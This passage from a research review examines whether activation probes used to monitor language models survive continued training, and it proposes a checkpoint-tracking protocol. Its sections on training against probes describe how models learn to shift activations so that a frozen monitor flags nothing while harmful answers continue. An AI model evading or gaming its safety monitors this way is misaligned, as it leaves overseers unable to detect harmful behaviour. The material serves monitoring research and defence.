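The frozen probe then reads A · h_new. Of 216 cases, 105 needed no repair, and this realignment repaired the other 111. Recovering half of the lost AUC counted as a repair, which is a lenient standard, but the average recovery was much higher. The personal-information probes, for example, returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes worse.

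Realignment has an advantage over refitting because the probe stays the same. A refitted probe can switch to a new cue in the labeled examples, whereas the map A is fitted without labels. But A is fitted to reproduce the old model's activations, so a successful repair shows only that the old activations can be predicted from the new ones, not that the new model still uses the property.

### When frozen probes last

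Tsatsos obtained a more encouraging result for safety data. When frozen probes from four base models were applied to chat and reasoning models trained from those bases, their AUC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The reasoning models had undergone substantial further training, on 800,000 examples written with a stronger model.

The two studies agree more than they first appear to. Duan's most durable probes distinguished unsafe requests from similar safe ones and, like Tsatsos's, used XSTest. Some of the stability may therefore come from this distinction or this set of prompts. The measurements also differed, since Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of a plain prompt, while Duan took them only from the last token of a prompt in chat format, where fine-tuning may change them more.

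*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that a frozen probe usually still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones after chat models had lost their refusals. However, the probe's old threshold often classified the prompts little better than chance.

In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) followed models through pretraining with probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. One type of probe is a small transformer that reads activations from many layers. When fitted at step 200,000 of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 run, it had an AUC of 0.764 at that step and 0.751 at the last pretraining checkpoint. The AUC of another type, which adds LoRA weights to the model, fell from 0.674 to 0.568 between the same two checkpoints.

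Liu and colleagues conclude that the link between activations and success is a stable property of the architecture. A simpler explanation is that the same questions stay hard throughout training. A probe that detected difficult questions at step 200,000 would still rank many of them correctly at the end, even if it captured little about the model. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the question would help decide between these explanations.

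### Drift that a rotation can't undo

At the other extreme, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. The information was still in the activations, since an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Fitting the map took about 7,000 pairs of activations and no labels.

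Dingeto then restricted the map to see what kind of change had occurred. A pure rotation recovered about half of the lost performance. Maps that could change only one or four directions recovered almost nothing, while maps that could both turn and stretch 16 to 64 directions recovered nearly all of it. A rotation preserves the distances between activations, so it can't undo training that stretches some directions and shrinks others. The change that makes a frozen probe fail therefore involves more than rotation.

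The models were small networks trained on artificial stories and marketplace descriptions, so the 1,500 steps are weak evidence of how quickly probes would fail in a large model. The breakdown of the drift is also based on little evidence, because it covers three pairs of networks and only one pair consisted of an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same model. The other two pairs were models trained from different random seeds.

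In another experiment in the same paper, information did disappear. Dingeto trained models to move their activations closer to a reconstruction made from a written description of those activations. Details missing from the reconstruction faded from the activations, and new probes couldn't find them either. The models' ability to predict text was unchanged, so ordinary performance scores would not have revealed the loss.

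A frozen probe's score can also fall because the model's beliefs changed. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents that described invented companies and people as real. A probe fitted to the original model separated real things from fictional ones with an AUC of 0.84 before this training and 0.65 after. The model's answers also changed, and it now gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%.

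Refitting could hide such a change. The labels for a new probe would still list Harry Potter as fictional. The probe might use some other feature that separates fictional characters from real people, and its accuracy could recover even if the model's beliefs hadn't. After a later stage of preference training, the frozen probe's AUC was back up to 0.75, so someone who tested only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the lowest point.

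### When the probe is the training target

In the examples so far, training changed the probes' scores only as a side effect. A developer could also train a model to get a good score from a probe, as the unlearning method PARS does to hide the forget set. The score is then no longer good evidence, because training can improve it without changing the behavior.

Suppose a probe flags an answer as harmful if its score is above zero, and that harmful answers score +1 and harmless ones −1. Training that penalizes any score above −1 could shift all activations along the probe's direction until harmful answers score −2 and harmless ones −4. The penalty is then zero and the probe flags nothing, but the model may write the same harmful answers as before. A threshold of −3 would now separate the two groups as well as the threshold of 0 did before.

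*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports almost exactly this outcome. The researchers started with two models that complied with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, and an early Mistral chat model that had never learned to refuse. At each step the model wrote answers, a probe scored their activations, and LoRA training minimized

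> average of max(0, 1 + z) + β · KL(p₀ ‖ p)

where p₀ is the model before this training and p is the model during it. The KL penalty covers only harmless conversations.

The experiment compared three ways of handling the probe. The frozen probe never changed, the updated probe received some further training on the model's new activations after every step, and the retrained probe started from scratch each time. With frozen probes, the probe penalty fell to zero, but the models' score for harmful compliance stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for both harmful and harmless answers had shifted together across the probe's fixed boundary.

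Updated probes did reduce harmful compliance, and retrained ones behaved similarly. With these probes, a uniform shift helps the model only briefly, because the next version of the probe moves its boundary too. Both kinds of probe eventually turned up to 90° from their original direction.

The models didn't learn to refuse, however. At most 1% of their answers to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. One model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, and many other answers, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text. The results for honesty were cleaner. Qwen3-14B's answers stayed coherent, and its score on 100 prompts that pressured it to lie rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single updated probe and to 0.75 with a group of 16.

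The researchers then fitted fresh linear probes to the finished models. The table gives their best AUC at any layer for detecting harmful answers, after training against a single linear probe:

| Probe used in training | Harmful compliance | Fresh probe, Mistral | Fresh probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | Stayed above 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Updated | Fell substantially | 0.87 | 0.90 |
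| Retrained | Fell substantially | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Fresh probes still worked, including after training against groups of nonlinear probes, where they lost at most 0.04. With retrained probes, though, some later layers became harder to read. The paper presents these results as evidence against a view it attributes to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, that developers should never train on the signals they use to inspect a model.

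That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The fresh probes scored about the same whether or not the model had become safer, so their scores can't show whether the training worked. They were also fitted and tested on harmful and harmless answers from an existing dataset. When a model reads a harmful answer, its activations contain information about the answer's words, and a probe can use that information regardless of what the model would have written. The paper doesn't compare the probes with a text-only classifier.

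On the prompts used to measure honesty, fresh probes reached only 0.69 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 before training. The drop is small, but the probes were already weak monitors. The harmfulness runs lasted just 50 steps, and the researchers leave open what would happen under stronger optimization. Their result shows that training on a probe can leave a property decodable, at least under mild optimization.

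### A tracking protocol

These results suggest a way to follow a model through training that doesn't depend on any single score:

1. **Run frozen and refitted probes together.** Before training starts, choose the prompts, layers and token positions, and save the original activations so that realignment is possible later. At every checkpoint, record the frozen probe's AUC and its error rates at the original threshold, since the ranking can survive when the threshold fails. Fit each new probe on the same number of examples, with several random samples of them, to see how much of a change is noise. Include a text-only baseline.

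2. **Track a control property.** This should be something that safety training has no reason to affect, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If its frozen probe declines as much as the safety probe does, the activations are drifting in general. Tsatsos used 38 control directions with labels unrelated to safety and found that, in the reasoning models, they had rotated about as far as the safety direction. The rotation alone was therefore no sign that training had changed the models' treatment of safety in particular.

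3. **Check the model's behavior.** *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with the chat models they came from and found that a nearly identical refusal direction didn't guarantee a small loss of safety. Probes can miss capability losses too. When Liu and colleagues damaged a model with random noise, its average success rate fell from 50% to 29%, but their probe predicted a fall from 52% to 46%. The probe's AUC hardly changed, because it still ranked the questions well.

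4. **Intervene on the activations.** Push them along the probe's direction at each checkpoint, and compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same size. Count the damage as well as the repairs. At an early checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the activations toward the answer that the probe chose. This corrected 56 of 298 errors, compared with 12 for a random direction, but accuracy over all 400 prompts fell from 25.5% to 23.8%. Pushing toward the right answer, taken from the answer key, corrected 239. The model was already responsive to the intervention, so the low figure of 56 came at least partly from the probe choosing the wrong answers.

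5. **Keep one instrument out of training.** Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, scored their models with the probes used in training, with other probes held out from it, and with new ones fitted afterward. After SFT with a probe penalty, the training probes had an AUC of 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.957 to 0.973 for new ones, a sign that the model had partly learned to evade the probes it trained against. The held-out instrument should preferably differ in kind from the training probe, with other data, other layers or another method, so that evading one doesn't automatically mean evading both. Developers also shouldn't use it to choose between checkpoints. Picking the checkpoint with the best score is a weak form of training on that score, and after enough rounds of selection it would need replacing.
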